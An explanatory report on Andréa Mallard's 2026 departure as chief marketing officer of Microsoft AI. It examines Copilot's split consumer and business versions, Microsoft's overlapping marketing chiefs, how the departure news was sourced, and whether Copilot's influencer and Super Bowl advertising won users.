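# Andréa Mallard's departure as Microsoft AI's marketing chief

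## What is Microsoft AI, and who was in charge of marketing Copilot?

In August 2026 Microsoft confirmed that Andréa Mallard, chief marketing officer of its Microsoft AI division since January, was leaving the post to move to Europe to be nearer her father, who is in poor health. Jared Spataro, another Microsoft executive, is taking over the marketing of Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and Microsoft does not plan to hire a successor to Mallard, according to Infobae's *La directora de marketing de Microsoft AI deja la compañía* (2026).

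Mallard was one of at least four Microsoft executives who could claim some responsibility for marketing Copilot. This arrangement developed in just over two years, during which Microsoft built the assistant in two parts of the company and marketed it largely from a third.

### One name, two products

Copilot is a chatbot that answers typed or spoken requests using a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue it. Most of Copilot's models have come from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. It launched the chatbot in February 2023 as Bing Chat, a feature of its search engine, and a month later announced a separate assistant for office work, Microsoft 365 Copilot. That autumn, Microsoft began to gather its chatbots under the Copilot name, so the brand covered both the former Bing Chat and the office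 assistant, which had little in common commercially.

Consumer Copilot is for private individuals. It is free, comes with Windows, Bing and the Edge browser, and is also available as a separate app. Users choose for themselves whether to use it or ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Some users pay for more. In January 2024 Microsoft introduced Copilot Pro, a $20-a-month subscription, and it later added Copilot features to its household subscriptions to Word, Excel and the other Office programs. In its guide for organisations, Microsoft recommends the free version for personal tasks that need only information from the internet.

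Microsoft 365 Copilot is sold differently, usually to employers, who pay for a licence, or paid seat, for each member of staff. In July 2023 Microsoft set the price at $30 per user per month, on top of the firm's existing Microsoft 365 subscription. From November 2023 it sold the product to large companies taking more than 300 licences, so the smallest such order cost over $108,000 a year.

For that money, the employer gets an assistant that can read the firm's own material. According to TechTarget, a service called Microsoft Graph gives Copilot access to the customer's chats, emails and documents, limited to what each employee has permission to open. In Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages, the business version could summarise up to 30 days of chat, which Copilot Pro could not do. It competes with the business editions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the choice between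 them is made by managers and IT departments who have to justify their spending.

The border between the two versions was never clean. In January 2025 Microsoft gave the name Microsoft 365 Copilot to the general app from which people open Word or Excel, although the paid assistant already had that name. Microsoft also used the Copilot name across all the applications of the Microsoft 365 suite, as BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) noted in a review of the company's advertising claims. (BBB National Programs is a body through which American industry polices itself.)

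By January 2026, Microsoft let employees use the Copilot features of a household subscription on work files in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, even if their employer had bought no Copilot seats. The employer's administrators could switch this off. Someone who uses Copilot this way is both a consumer and a business user, so it is hard to say which marketing department should market to them.

### The division that Suleyman ran

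In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2024), told employees on 19 March that he was forming a new organisation called Microsoft AI. He put Mustafa Suleyman in charge. Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, now part of Google, and later the start-up Inflection. Several Inflection staff joined him, including Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. Their task was to advance Copilot and Microsoft's other consumer AI products and research, so Nadella moved the Copilot, Bing and Edge teams under Suleyman.

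The Microsoft AI division handled only part of Microsoft's AI work. Rajesh Jha, another of Nadella's executive vice presidents, continued to build Copilot for Microsoft 365 and was to work closely with Suleyman. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, remained responsible for AI strategy across the company. So from the division's first day, different executives were developing Copilot for consumers and for organisations.

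Judging by Nadella's memo, Suleyman did not get a marketing department either. Nadella named the teams that were moving, which built products, and said that nothing else changed in other organisations, so the people who marketed Copilot stayed in the company's central marketing group. Suleyman later began hiring for marketing himself. The Information, citing two people briefed on the matter, reported that Microsoft had hired Mark D'Arcy, a marketing executive at Meta for a decade, as creative director of consumer Copilot. D'Arcy was to report to Suleyman and oversee the product, its design and its branding.

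Mallard joined the division in January 2026. By then it had about 10,000 employees and had started releasing its own language models. Storyboard18 listed its main consumer products as Copilot, Bing, Edge and GroupMe, a group messaging app, and reported that the division had adopted new branding and a redesigned website in late 2025.

### Why Microsoft has several chief marketing officers

A chief marketing officer (CMO) is the executive responsible for how a company, or part of it, presents what it sells. Microsoft's company-wide CMO leads product marketing, brand, advertising, research, events and communications, according to Microsoft's official biography, *Takeshi Numoto*.

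Product marketing is the least familiar item on that list and, for Copilot, the most contested. Product marketers work out who a product is for, what to promise those buyers, and how to package and launch it. Brand and advertising staff then turn the promise into a campaign, and media buyers buy the airtime and ad space. These jobs can sit in different departments, as they eventually did at Microsoft.

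Microsoft also gives the CMO title to the heads of marketing for particular customer groups or products. Chris Capossela was the company's CMO until October 2023, in charge of marketing to consumers and businesses worldwide. Pitch reported that Takeshi Numoto was commercial CMO at the same time, responsible for marketing to organisations. Yusuf Mehdi had been consumer CMO since June 2018, according to his own career profile, which is reproduced in Stackforce's *Yusuf Mehdi*. The Xbox games business had its own CMO until mid-2024. In April 2025 Microsoft's corporate blog published posts a day apart by Alysa Taylor, as CMO for "Commercial Cloud & AI", and Jared Spataro, as CMO for "AI at Work".

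This system makes sense because a games console, a cloud contract and a free chatbot have different buyers, and a company with $282 billion in yearly revenue can afford a specialist for each. It works less well when one product belongs to several groups at once.

### Three reorganisations in two years

In October 2023, Capossela left after 32 years, and Nadella announced in *A change to Microsoft marketing leadership* that he was promoting both of Capossela's deputies. Numoto became company-wide CMO, reporting to Nadella. Mehdi kept the consumer title, became an executive vice president and joined the senior leadership team, reporting to Numoto. GeekWire also described Mehdi as reporting to Numoto.

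Mehdi had led the launches of several of Microsoft's AI services that year, and Nadella now asked him to lead product marketing for Copilot too. Nadella did not limit the role to the consumer version. Microsoft had started to unite its chatbots under the Copilot name a month earlier, and most of the events that later made Copilot hard to divide had not yet happened.

The founding of Microsoft AI five months later changed Mehdi's position but not his job. Suleyman, who now developed consumer Copilot, reported directly to Nadella. Mehdi, who marketed it, reported to Numoto, who reported to Nadella, so the two men had no common superior below the chief executive.

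Mehdi's share of the work then grew. When Kathleen Hall, the chief brand officer, left in June 2024 after 16 years, Numoto reorganized the marketing group. He merged the global creative, advertising, branding and operations teams with Mehdi's consumer marketing team to "create stronger alignment across our Microsoft and Copilot brand", according to an internal memo quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Chief Brand Officer Kathleen Hall Is Leaving*.

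Numoto kept global media, strategic partnerships and the company's dealings with advertising agencies under his own supervision, and hired Bryson Gordon to run them. Even so, this was probably when Copilot's marketing came closest to having a single owner, because Mehdi ran product marketing, the brand and the creative staff, and Numoto, his boss, oversaw the rest.

On 1 October 2025 Nadella made Judson Althoff, until then head of sales, chief executive of Microsoft's commercial business, which covers everything it sells to companies and public bodies. He also moved Numoto and the marketing team into Althoff's organisation. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Promotes Sales Chief Althoff to Help Free Up Nadella* (2025) reported that the aim was to give Nadella and his engineering leaders more time for technical work.

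Consumer marketing fitted badly into a commercial organisation, and Nadella made an exception for it in *Accelerating our commercial growth*. Numoto would report to Althoff as CMO but would still report to Nadella on consumer marketing, corporate brand and communications, business models and planning.

Numoto, the company CMO, now had two superiors with unequal claims on his time. Mary Jo Foley (2025), a journalist who has followed Microsoft for decades, put the commercial business at about $220 billion of the company's $282 billion in revenue for the 2025 fiscal year, or 78 per cent. There is no record of whether Numoto gave consumer Copilot less attention as a result. But the formal position of consumer marketing had become odd, because it sat inside an organisation built to sell to companies and did not report to that organisation's chief.

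### Who held what in January 2026

Microsoft added one more CMO to this structure. MediaPost's *Microsoft Hires First 'AI CMO,' Pushing Intelligence Into Ads* reports that Mallard, who came from the image-sharing site Pinterest, took up a new post at Microsoft AI and reported to Suleyman. Spataro and Taylor already had "AI" in their titles, so the headline's "first" needs qualification. Mallard's position was still new in that she was a CMO inside the division that built consumer Copilot, outside Numoto's line of command.

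| Name | Title | Products or field | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeshi Numoto | Executive vice president and chief marketing officer | Microsoft's marketing worldwide | Judson Althoff; Satya Nadella for consumer marketing, brand, communications and planning |
| Yusuf Mehdi | Executive vice president and consumer chief marketing officer | Copilot, Windows, Surface devices, Microsoft 365 subscriptions, Bing and Edge; also global brand and advertising | Takeshi Numoto |
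| Jared Spataro | Chief marketing officer, AI at Work | Copilot, Microsoft 365, Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, for organisations | Not named in his Microsoft profile |
| Andréa Mallard | Chief marketing officer, Microsoft AI | The division's products: Copilot, Bing, Edge and GroupMe | Mustafa Suleyman |

Three of the four rows name Copilot, and Numoto's implies it. Spataro's role is the easiest to define. Microsoft's speaker profile *Jared Spataro* describes his job as helping organisations use AI to solve business problems and cut costs, and his team also studies the future of work. GeekWire (2025) gives him the same title. His customers were employers, and his main product was Microsoft 365 Copilot. His work overlapped only slightly with that of Mehdi, who marketed the household subscriptions. Household subscribers could use Copilot in the same Word and Excel apps, and on the same work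 files, as employees whose firms had bought seats.

Mehdi's and Mallard's roles overlapped almost completely. In the profile that Stackforce reproduces, Mehdi said he led product marketing for "Microsoft AI and Copilot", along with Bing and Edge. Microsoft AI is the division that had just appointed Mallard, and the other three are its best-known products. The length of service given in the profile suggests it dates from about spring 2026, so the line was still there some months after she arrived. But some people leave such profiles unchanged for years, so the wording alone proves little.

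Journalists, however, saw Mehdi's role the same way. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s Copilot marketing chief is leaving* is about Mehdi and describes him as head of product marketing for AI and Copilot. A reader who saw that headline in 2026 could easily have thought it was about Mallard.

In reporting Mallard's appointment, neither MediaPost nor Storyboard18 said how she and Mehdi would divide the work. A reasonable split might have been for Mallard to build the division's reputation while Mehdi launched products and ran campaigns. Even then, she would have needed the creative and advertising teams that Numoto had given Mehdi in 2024, and Gordon's media group for airtime. If D'Arcy was still in his post, he was in charge of Copilot's branding within her own division.

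Mallard reported through Suleyman to Nadella. Mehdi reported through Numoto, who answered to Nadella on consumer matters and to Althoff on the rest. Only Nadella was over both reporting lines, so a disagreement between them might have to go all the way up to him. He had spent the previous autumn freeing up his time for technical work. He dealt with the product side first. In Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update* in March 2026, he put the consumer and commercial versions of Copilot under one executive.

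## Who is Andréa Mallard, and what was announced about her departure?

Mallard had been at Microsoft for about two months when Nadella put both versions of Copilot under one executive. She had spent the previous seven years at Pinterest, and most of her earlier work was also for consumer brands.

### From IDEO to Pinterest

Mallard studied international politics and English literature at Queen's University in Canada, then earned a master's degree at the London School of Economics. In The WIE Suite's *Andréa Mallard on Building Products Worth Marketing* (2025), an interview published a few weeks before she changed jobs, she recalled turning down a sought-after internship near home to tend bar in Paris. By her count, she has since lived in ten cities in five countries.

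She spent about eight years at IDEO, a design consultancy, where she led the brand strategy practice as a design director in the United States and Europe. She then spent four years as chief marketing officer (CMO) of Omada Health, an online health care provider, and later held the same role at Athleta, the sportswear brand of the clothing company Gap. Pinterest hired her from Athleta in 2018 as its first CMO. She started on 29 October and reported to the chief operating officer, Françoise Brougher.

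At Pinterest, Mallard built the global marketing organisation and helped guide the brand through its 2019 stock market listing, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Names Andréa Mallard CMO*. Her job then grew beyond marketing. Pinterest's company profile, *Andréa Mallard*, lists communications, research and product design among her duties and describes them together as a "super-function". She told The WIE Suite that it included half of Pinterest's product team.

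That is a lot of control for a marketing chief, and far more than Microsoft seemed to offer. Other executives there already ran the creative, media and design work for Copilot, and the reports of Mallard's appointment in MediaPost, GeekWire and Storyboard18 did not mention any authority over the product.

The difference matters because Mallard thought marketing depended on the product, and someone who believes this needs a say in what the product does. In the same interview she said that good marketing chiefs had to be good product people first, and that a company could not market its way out of a "broken experience". She also told Campaign Asia-Pacific, in *Pinterest global CMO Andréa Mallard exits after eight years*, that marketing chiefs should be "truth tellers", with no gap between the product and the story about it.

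### Selling an AI system as good for its users

At Pinterest, her work most relevant to the Microsoft job concerned the recommendation system, the AI that chooses which pictures each user sees. Such a system can learn from what people look at, but people also look at things that anger or upset them, so it may learn to show them more of those things.

Under its chief executive, Bill Ready, Pinterest gave more weight to what people saved. Mallard explained that people save a cake they want to bake next week or a house they dream of living in. A system that learns from those choices will show more cakes and houses and less inflammatory content. Pinterest also pushed provocative news further down the feed.

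Investors disliked the change at first. Mallard told Campaign Asia-Pacific that the share price fell by about 20 per cent and that the leadership team decided the change was worth it. The company then had nine consecutive quarters of user growth and returned to operating profit. This does not prove that the new system caused the growth, and the strategy was Ready's as much as hers. But when she joined Microsoft, she was one of the few marketing chiefs who could describe a company that had changed its AI for its users' sake and done well afterwards.

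She had also argued for a healthier internet. When Pinterest became the first social media platform to sign the Inspired Internet Pledge, a call for technology companies to make the internet safer and healthier, she discussed it with MediaCat at the Cannes Lions advertising festival (*Pinterest's CMO Andréa Mallard*). In Queen's University's profile of its former student, *Pinterest Chief Marketing Officer (CMO) Andréa Mallard*, she said she would never join a company she did not think was "fundamentally a net positive for the world". In December 2025 she said AI was at an "inflection point", where companies could use it to amplify anxiety and division or design it for inspiration and wellbeing.

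Pinterest could point to a feed that had visibly changed, but Copilot was a different sort of product. People use an assistant to get answers and finish tasks, and choosing cheerful content would not restore the trust it loses when its answers are wrong.

### The job as she described it in January

Lee (2026) reported in *Pinterest CMO Andréa Mallard exits after eight years* on January 8 that a Pinterest spokeswoman had confirmed Mallard was in her last week at the company. Less than two weeks later, Mallard announced her new job on LinkedIn.

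Her post was mostly about trust. She called AI "the most consequential technological shift of my lifetime" and wrote that it would shape children's lives in ways that are hard to predict. In a passage that GeekWire quoted, she wrote that she had joined to help build a technology that "truly earns the trust needed to serve human potential".

In the post, Mallard quoted what Suleyman had said the week before at a meeting of the whole division: "AI must work in service of people. Not the other way around. Ever." She wrote that the idea kept coming up in her conversations with new colleagues, and that it demanded "deep vigilance at every step".

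MediaPost connected the line with "humanistic superintelligence", Suleyman's term for advanced AI that always works in the service of people. So the message she meant to promote was closely tied to the programme of Suleyman, her new boss. Two months later, Microsoft moved him from Copilot to a team working on superintelligence.

In the passages that reporters quoted, Mallard's one concrete plan was to enlarge the Microsoft AI marketing team over the following months. She invited people interested in "human-centred AI" to get in touch, according to BestMediaInfo's *Andréa Mallard joins Microsoft AI in Chief Marketing Officer role*. Whether she hired many of them is not publicly known. The quoted passages don't mention how many people should use Copilot or how Microsoft might win them from ChatGPT.

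In the post, Mallard also named Mehdi alongside Suleyman among the leaders she had come to work with, so she evidently expected her job to overlap with Mehdi's. However, *Andréa Mallard steps in as chief marketing officer at Microsoft AI*, an Indian trade report, placed her in Suleyman's leadership team.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies use, had also recently appointed its first chief marketing officer, Alison Wagonfeld, a long-serving Google executive. Storyboard18 described Mallard's and Wagonfeld's appointments as part of a rush to hire people who could turn complicated technology into a brand the public trusts.

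### What came out in August, and from whom

News that she was leaving was public by 19 August 2026. That evening in China, early morning on the American east coast, the financial site 东方财富网 published a two-line news flash, *微软人工智能首席营销官据悉将离职* (2026). The headline means "Microsoft AI's chief marketing officer reportedly to leave", and the flash gave no reason for her departure.

Infobae published a much fuller account the next day. It repeats reporting by Business Insider, which had seen an internal memo from Mehdi telling staff about the departure. Microsoft afterwards confirmed Mallard's plans and praised her work. Infobae mixes these statements with information from unnamed people and information with no stated source, so the claims need to be sorted by where they came from.

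| What Infobae reported | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Mallard is giving up her post | Mehdi's memo; Microsoft confirmed her plans |
| She is moving to Europe to be nearer her father, who is in poor health | No separate source named; probably among the plans that Microsoft confirmed |
| She will stay on as an adviser until early 2027 | No separate source named; probably among the plans that Microsoft confirmed |
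| She contributed to Copilot's marketing strategy and pushed for a more unified product | Mehdi's memo |
| Microsoft is reorganising its marketing teams while it combines the versions of Copilot | Unnamed people familiar with the situation |
| Jared Spataro takes over the marketing of Copilot | No source named |
| Microsoft does not plan to hire a direct replacement | No source named, and hedged in the wording |

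Mallard's departure is the best-supported claim, since Mehdi announced it in writing and Microsoft confirmed it. The move to Europe and the advisory role are nearly as well supported because both are naturally part of Mallard's "plans", but Infobae does not specify what Microsoft's confirmation covered.

The handover to Spataro is less well supported. Infobae states that Spataro, whose portfolio Microsoft calls AI Business Solutions, will now direct Copilot's marketing, but it doesn't attribute this to anyone. The statement comes right after the remarks of the unnamed people, who may well be its source.

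The claim that nobody will succeed Mallard is even weaker. A subheading in the article states as fact that Microsoft will not look for a direct replacement, but the text below it uses *tendría previsto*, a conditional form that Spanish-language journalists use for reports they cannot vouch for. The wording translates roughly as "Microsoft reportedly has no plans". Even without seeking a "direct" replacement, the company could hire a senior marketer for consumer Copilot under another title.

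Mallard's reason for leaving and Microsoft's reasons for not filling her post became public through different channels. Her reason is a family matter, which nobody in Infobae's account disputes. The reorganisation may explain why Microsoft does not want another chief marketing officer in the division, but it does not show why Mallard decided to leave. Her advisory role does not reveal much either, because companies often make such arrangements with departing executives.

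Mehdi's praise is harder to weigh. He credited Mallard with pressing for a more unified Copilot, and Infobae lists among her initiatives the promotion of a single app that would combine its different versions. The merger had already begun when the news broke. *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* (Herrera, 2026) had reported its start on 13 August. But farewell memos are usually generous, and Nadella had set the company on this course in March, when Mallard was still new. The published account of the memo doesn't show whether she argued for the single app from the start or mainly worked out how to present it.

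It is also a little odd that the memo came from Mehdi, since Mallard was outside his line of command in January. She may have come under him after Suleyman's move in March, or he may have been the most senior marketing executive close to Copilot. Thurrott's *Microsoft’s Consumer Chief Marketing Officer Yusuf Mehdi Announces His Departure* had reported that Mehdi was also leaving.

Infobae does not quote Mallard about leaving. No news outlet appears to have reported a new job for her, or any later comment from her, by early December 2026. When she joined Microsoft, she was on the boards of the rowing machine maker Hydrow, the consultancy TwentyFirstCenturyBrand, and Kajabi, which sells software to people who teach online.

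### Six months or seven?

Infobae's headline and text both say she spent barely six months at Microsoft, but the dates from January indicate a longer stay.

Mallard wrote in the LinkedIn post, quoted in Pitch's *Andrea Mallard joins Microsoft AI as CMO*, that she had begun "just under two weeks ago". Storyboard18 reported on the post on the morning of 21 January in India, which was the evening of 20 January in the United States. She would therefore have started around 7 or 8 January, or slightly earlier if the post had been up for a day or two. That was also her last week at Pinterest, so either she changed jobs within the week or she was rounding up. Even if she began the following Monday, 12 January, she had been in the job for seven months and a week when the news broke on 19 August.

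Her full term was probably longer, because Infobae gives no date for her last day as marketing chief. If she remains an adviser until early 2027, her whole connection with Microsoft will have lasted about a year. (The press had rounded the other way in January, when several outlets gave her eight years at Pinterest. It was seven years and ten weeks.)

Pinterest named Claudine Cheever of Amazon as Mallard's successor within about two weeks of confirming that Mallard was leaving. Mallard was the first person to hold her post at Microsoft, and the company may not fill it again. Seven months is a short time to change how the public sees a product, and the Copilot campaigns that Infobae mentions from her time there began before she arrived.

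## What did Copilot's advertising try, and did it win consumers?

Microsoft had been advertising Copilot to consumers for almost two years when Mallard arrived. In February 2024 it bought 60 seconds during the Super Bowl, the National Football League's championship game, which has the most expensive advertising slots on American television. Axios' *Microsoft's game-changing Super Bowl ad* (2024) describes the film, in which ordinary people repeat what others have said they will never do, such as open a business, get a degree or make a movie. The promise was that AI would help them do these things and would not take their jobs.

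That broad message suited anyone with an ambition. The later campaigns had narrower audiences, shifting in nine months from young women on TikTok to people who work in Excel.

### The influencers

*Microsoft bets on influencers like Alix Earle to close the gap* (Forgash, 2025) reported that Microsoft had struggled to attract consumers, especially those under 30, and had recruited influencers to reach them. Mehdi, the consumer marketing chief, called Copilot a "challenger brand" in this market. He wanted the influencers to adopt Copilot as their preferred chatbot and then recommend it to their followers.

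The best known of them was Alix Earle, 24, who had 12.6 million followers on Instagram and TikTok. In a May 2025 video, she asked Copilot how to look younger, because some of her followers had said she looked 40. It recommended a good skincare routine. The video, captioned "Copilot is my mentor & therapist", got 15.4 million views on TikTok, almost twice her following there.

Microsoft also wanted to reach women aged 18 to 34, so it hired Brigette and Danielle Pheloung, twin sisters who post about fashion and beauty. They asked Copilot for 1970s- and 1980s-style outfits, and it suggested that Danielle stuff socks into her shirt as shoulder pads. Brandon Edelman, who had 1.7 million followers, talked to Copilot about dating, travel and impostor syndrome. Most of his videos ran on Copilot's own TikTok account, which had only 176,000 followers, so Microsoft made little use of his audience.

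According to Forgash, the campaign drew hundreds of millions of views. Mehdi told her that influencers already gave Microsoft more for its money than traditional media did, but he offered no figures, and neither he nor the influencers would disclose the fees.

In February 2026, CNBC reported that Google and Microsoft were paying some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for a series of posts over several months (Shibu, 2026, *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*). The evidence is thin, since CNBC attributed the range to one unnamed person familiar with the deals, in a passage quoted in Plunkett's *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*.

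There is also no sign that the range applies to Earle. It covers two companies, and Shibu says these campaigns run mostly where professional or technically minded people will see them. Many creators earn much less. Megan Lieu, a business influencer who has promoted AI products, told CNBC that her biggest contracts were usually worth around $30,000.

### A football scout with a spreadsheet

Microsoft's ad for the Super Bowl of 8 February 2026 showed a different scene. A football scout watches a young player run 40 yards in under five seconds, then opens Copilot in Excel to narrow a list of candidates by their statistics. He asks it for players with leadership skills and for a profile of the one likely to make over a hundred tackles. The chosen player then knocks down an assistant coach, and the scout says, "That's the guy," according to the summary in *Microsoft Copilot Super Bowl 2026 TV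 Spot* (2026), a catalogue page from the television ad measurement company iSpot.

Microsoft has not disclosed what it paid. The Independent's *Super Bowl ads try to overcome tough times* reports an average price of $8 million for 30 seconds, with a handful of spots above $10 million.

At those prices, Mehdi's claim about influencers is at least plausible. The 2025 game had 127.7 million American viewers, so 30 seconds at the 2026 average price would cost about 6 cents per viewer for an audience that size. If Earle had received $600,000, the two videos whose views Forgash counts would have cost about 2.5 cents per view. But a TikTok view may last only a moment, and one person can account for several views.

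Reviewers mostly agreed on what the Super Bowl ad did but disagreed on whether that was enough. Barnett (2026), in *Super Bowl Hot Take*, thought Microsoft had concentrated on technical uses and missed a chance to define its brand. Adweek's *Creatives React* (2026) reported that the ad had failed to impress advertising creatives. West Virginia University Marketing Communications' *The Ads We Came to Watch* (2026) was more favourable, praising Microsoft, Google and the doorbell maker Ring for showing how AI could support people in everyday life.

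A student panel at Northwestern University gave Copilot's Super Bowl ad a B. Kellogg School of Management's *2026 Kellogg Super Bowl Ad Review Results* (2026) explains that the ad made its point clearly but was "not the most memorable ad on the field". Google also ran a product demonstration and took first place. Its ad showed Gemini helping with a move to a new house, which far more viewers have done than choose a linebacker from a spreadsheet, the task in Copilot's ad. The reviewers liked that Google's ad dealt with the worries of moving as well as the software.

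Microsoft also had a lot of competition that evening. According to Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* (2026), 15 of the 66 commercials were for AI companies or made with AI. Anthropic attacked OpenAI, which was about to test advertisements in ChatGPT, by promising that Claude would have none. OpenAI presented AI as a way to do things people could not do before. In Amazon's commercial, the actor Chris Hemsworth imagined that the company's assistant, Alexa+, was trying to kill him. The Kellogg panel gave Anthropic an A and gave both OpenAI and Amazon a C.

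The social media analysis firm Meltwater found that nearly half of the online mentions of the AI Super Bowl commercials were negative, but those commercials accounted for only 6 per cent of all mentions of Super Bowl ads. Marketing Brew does not give a separate figure for Copilot.

The reviewers also did not address what the scout ad was supposed to make viewers do next. The scout uses the paid version of Copilot inside Excel, and the free Copilot app does not appear. The most prominent Copilot ad of Mallard's time therefore promoted an Office feature, although her division's own product was the free assistant.

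Microsoft's accounts fit this reading. On the earnings call for January to March 2026, the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, gave "higher Copilot advertising spend" as one reason operating expenses had risen by 11 per cent in the segment that contains Microsoft 365 (Microsoft, 2026). She did not mention Copilot advertising when she explained the costs of the segment with Windows, Bing and Xbox. She gave no amount, and the Microsoft 365 segment also includes household subscriptions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the spending was aimed at consumers.

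### Autumn 2026: back to the office

The autumn advertising continued to feature football and Excel. *Prime-time AI* (Schlosser, 2026) reported that Copilot got some of the attention when NBC broadcast the Seattle Seahawks' first game of the season on 9 September. The commentator pointed out Microsoft's new Surface devices, in bright green cases matching the team's color, in the Seattle coaches' box.

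In a television commercial from the same autumn, an office worker named Kyle uses Copilot to improve his data analysis in Excel and outdoes a colleague, according to iSpot's *Microsoft Copilot TV Spot, 'Competitive'* (2026). iSpot also lists a second Copilot commercial, "Carmen". Neither the cost of these commercials nor the size of their audience is public.

Kyle, a man who wants to look good at work, would have been an odd choice for the 2025 campaign, when Mehdi said Copilot was about "empowering you to be the best you". By autumn 2026, Microsoft was merging the consumer and business versions of Copilot, and Kyle could plausibly use either.

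### How much of this was Mallard's?

Judging by the dates, very little of this advertising seems to have been Mallard's work. Earle's video is from May 2025 and Forgash's article from November, when Mallard was still at Pinterest. GeekWire reported that D'Arcy, the division's creative director, had also joined before her, to work on Copilot's marketing with the engineering, design and advertising teams.

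The Super Bowl spot ran a month into Mallard's time at Microsoft, and Infobae lists it among the campaigns of those months. But iSpot's catalogue entry for the ad is dated 9 January, within a few days of her start, so Microsoft must have chosen the idea and filmed it earlier. She may have had a say in the final cut or the publicity, but nobody has reported that she did.

The autumn commercials appeared after the news of her departure. Companies often plan commercials months ahead, so she could have helped shape these, but again there is no evidence either way. The only other evidence of her performance is the praise in Mehdi's memo, which can't be checked against any particular advertisement. The reception of the Super Bowl spot is a poor guide to how well she did her job.

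### How many people used Copilot?

On 29 October 2025, Nadella told investors that Microsoft's "family of Copilots" had passed 150 million monthly active users, according to the company's call transcript (Microsoft, 2025). This is the largest figure in circulation for Copilot's use. Forgash compared it with 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT and 650 million monthly users for Gemini. The comparison with ChatGPT favors Copilot because weekly users also count as monthly users, so ChatGPT's monthly total must have been at least 800 million.

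Sensor Tower, which estimates app and website use, produced far smaller numbers for Copilot. The daily figures in the table come from The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*. The May figures come from Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*, except for Copilot's monthly users, which were calculated from its market share.

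| Assistant | Daily users, February 2026 | Market share, May 2026 | Monthly users, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 440 million | 46.4% | 1.11 billion |
| Gemini | 82 million | 27.7% | 662 million |
| Claude | Not given | 10.3% | 245 million |
| Copilot | Just over 6 million | 1.6% | About 38 million |

The first three rows all imply the same total of about 2.4 billion users, counting a person once for each assistant they use, so Copilot's 1.6 per cent share is about 38 million users. Market share here measures unique users across mobile apps and the web, according to Sensor Tower (2026).

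The 150 million and the 6 million can both be right, because Sensor Tower's 6 million covers only one app. Microsoft's total covers the consumer assistant as well as Copilots for office work, programming, computer security, science and health. GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, had over 26 million users alone, though Nadella did not say how many of them used it in a given month.

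User counts also depend on the period measured. If 30 million people each open an app on one day a month, spread evenly, the app has 30 million monthly users but only a million on any given day. In the table, ChatGPT had about 73 times as many daily users as Copilot in February and about 29 times as many monthly users in May. Copilot's users may have come back less often, though their actual pattern of use is not public. Some of the difference could also come from people who used Copilot on the web, whom a count of app users would miss.

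Microsoft preferred to report growth. Daily users of the consumer app rose by nearly 50 per cent between the spring and summer quarters of 2025. In January, Microsoft (2026) said they had nearly tripled in a year, but gave no starting number. If Sensor Tower's 6 million is about right for the same app, Copilot had perhaps 2 million daily users a year earlier and gained 4 million, which is fast growth for Copilot but very small compared with ChatGPT's user numbers.

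Nadella gave no user figure for the consumer version of Copilot in his prepared remarks in April or July 2026. The July call dealt mainly with Copilot's progress in organisations, and Microsoft promised a "super app" for both consumers and organisations (Microsoft, 2026).

The newest figures, from the earnings call of 28 October 2026, show Copilot's daily users up nearly 50 per cent in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Nadella again gave no absolute number. He was now speaking of a single product for consumers and organisations, and he introduced the figures as evidence that customers used Copilot "to get real work done", so the whole increase could have come from use at work.

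So the advertising had not won consumers by May 2026, the last month with an available independent estimate of Copilot's share. Business Standard gives no earlier figure, so it is unclear whether the share was rising or falling.

Rivals had a chance to win consumers in the first months of 2026, because many people were leaving ChatGPT. Sensor Tower recorded a surge in US deletions of the ChatGPT app in March, after OpenAI agreed to work with the US Department of War. ChatGPT also began showing advertisements around that time. Claude's monthly users rose from 60 million in December to 245 million in May. Copilot was free and already installed on Windows computers, but by May it had less than a sixth of Claude's audience.

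### Did the advertising cause any of the growth?

Copilot might have done even worse without the campaigns, so its weak market position does not prove that they failed. Mehdi thought the influencers were working, and he gave Forgash an example. Earle had posted a video about Groups, a new feature that lets several people share a conversation with Copilot. The video had 7 million views on TikTok and 1.9 million on Instagram. Mehdi said people responded that they would try it, and he added that "we can see the usage it's driving".

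Groups was new, so some people would have tried it because they saw it in the app or read about it elsewhere, and a rise in use after Earle's video would include them. The strong summer of 2025 is also hard to attribute to her videos. It came soon after her first big one, but OpenAI also released GPT-5 that August, and Microsoft put the model into Copilot.

View counts do not help to separate these causes, because they include plays by people who already used Copilot and by people who had no intention of using it. EMARKETER's *Microsoft enlists Gen Z creators to humanize Copilot* cites a survey in which 33 per cent of people who bought something after seeing influencer content had already been interested in it. EMARKETER concludes that influencers mostly strengthen existing interest. One third of buyers is weak support for that conclusion, but the survey does show that a video does not always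 cause the sale that follows it.

Anindya Ghose, a marketing professor at New York University, told Forgash he doubted that Microsoft would continue the campaign if it had no effect, so he was "fairly certain it's working". This assumes that Microsoft had measured the effect properly. Companies also keep paying for advertising because a rival does, or because the number of views looks impressive in a presentation.

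A better test needs a comparison group that has not seen the advertisement. Microsoft could pick two million people who don't use Copilot and divide them at random into two equal groups. One group would see Earle's video as a paid advertisement in their feeds, and the other would see something unrelated. If 30,000 people in the first group and 25,000 in the second opened Copilot over the next month, the video would have brought in about 5,000 people, rather than the 30,000 Microsoft would have credited to it without the second group.

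The random division is essential because otherwise the people who had watched the video would probably be younger and already keener on new apps than those who had not. Microsoft would also need to check again after a few months, because someone who asks one question about skincare and never returns is not much of a gain.

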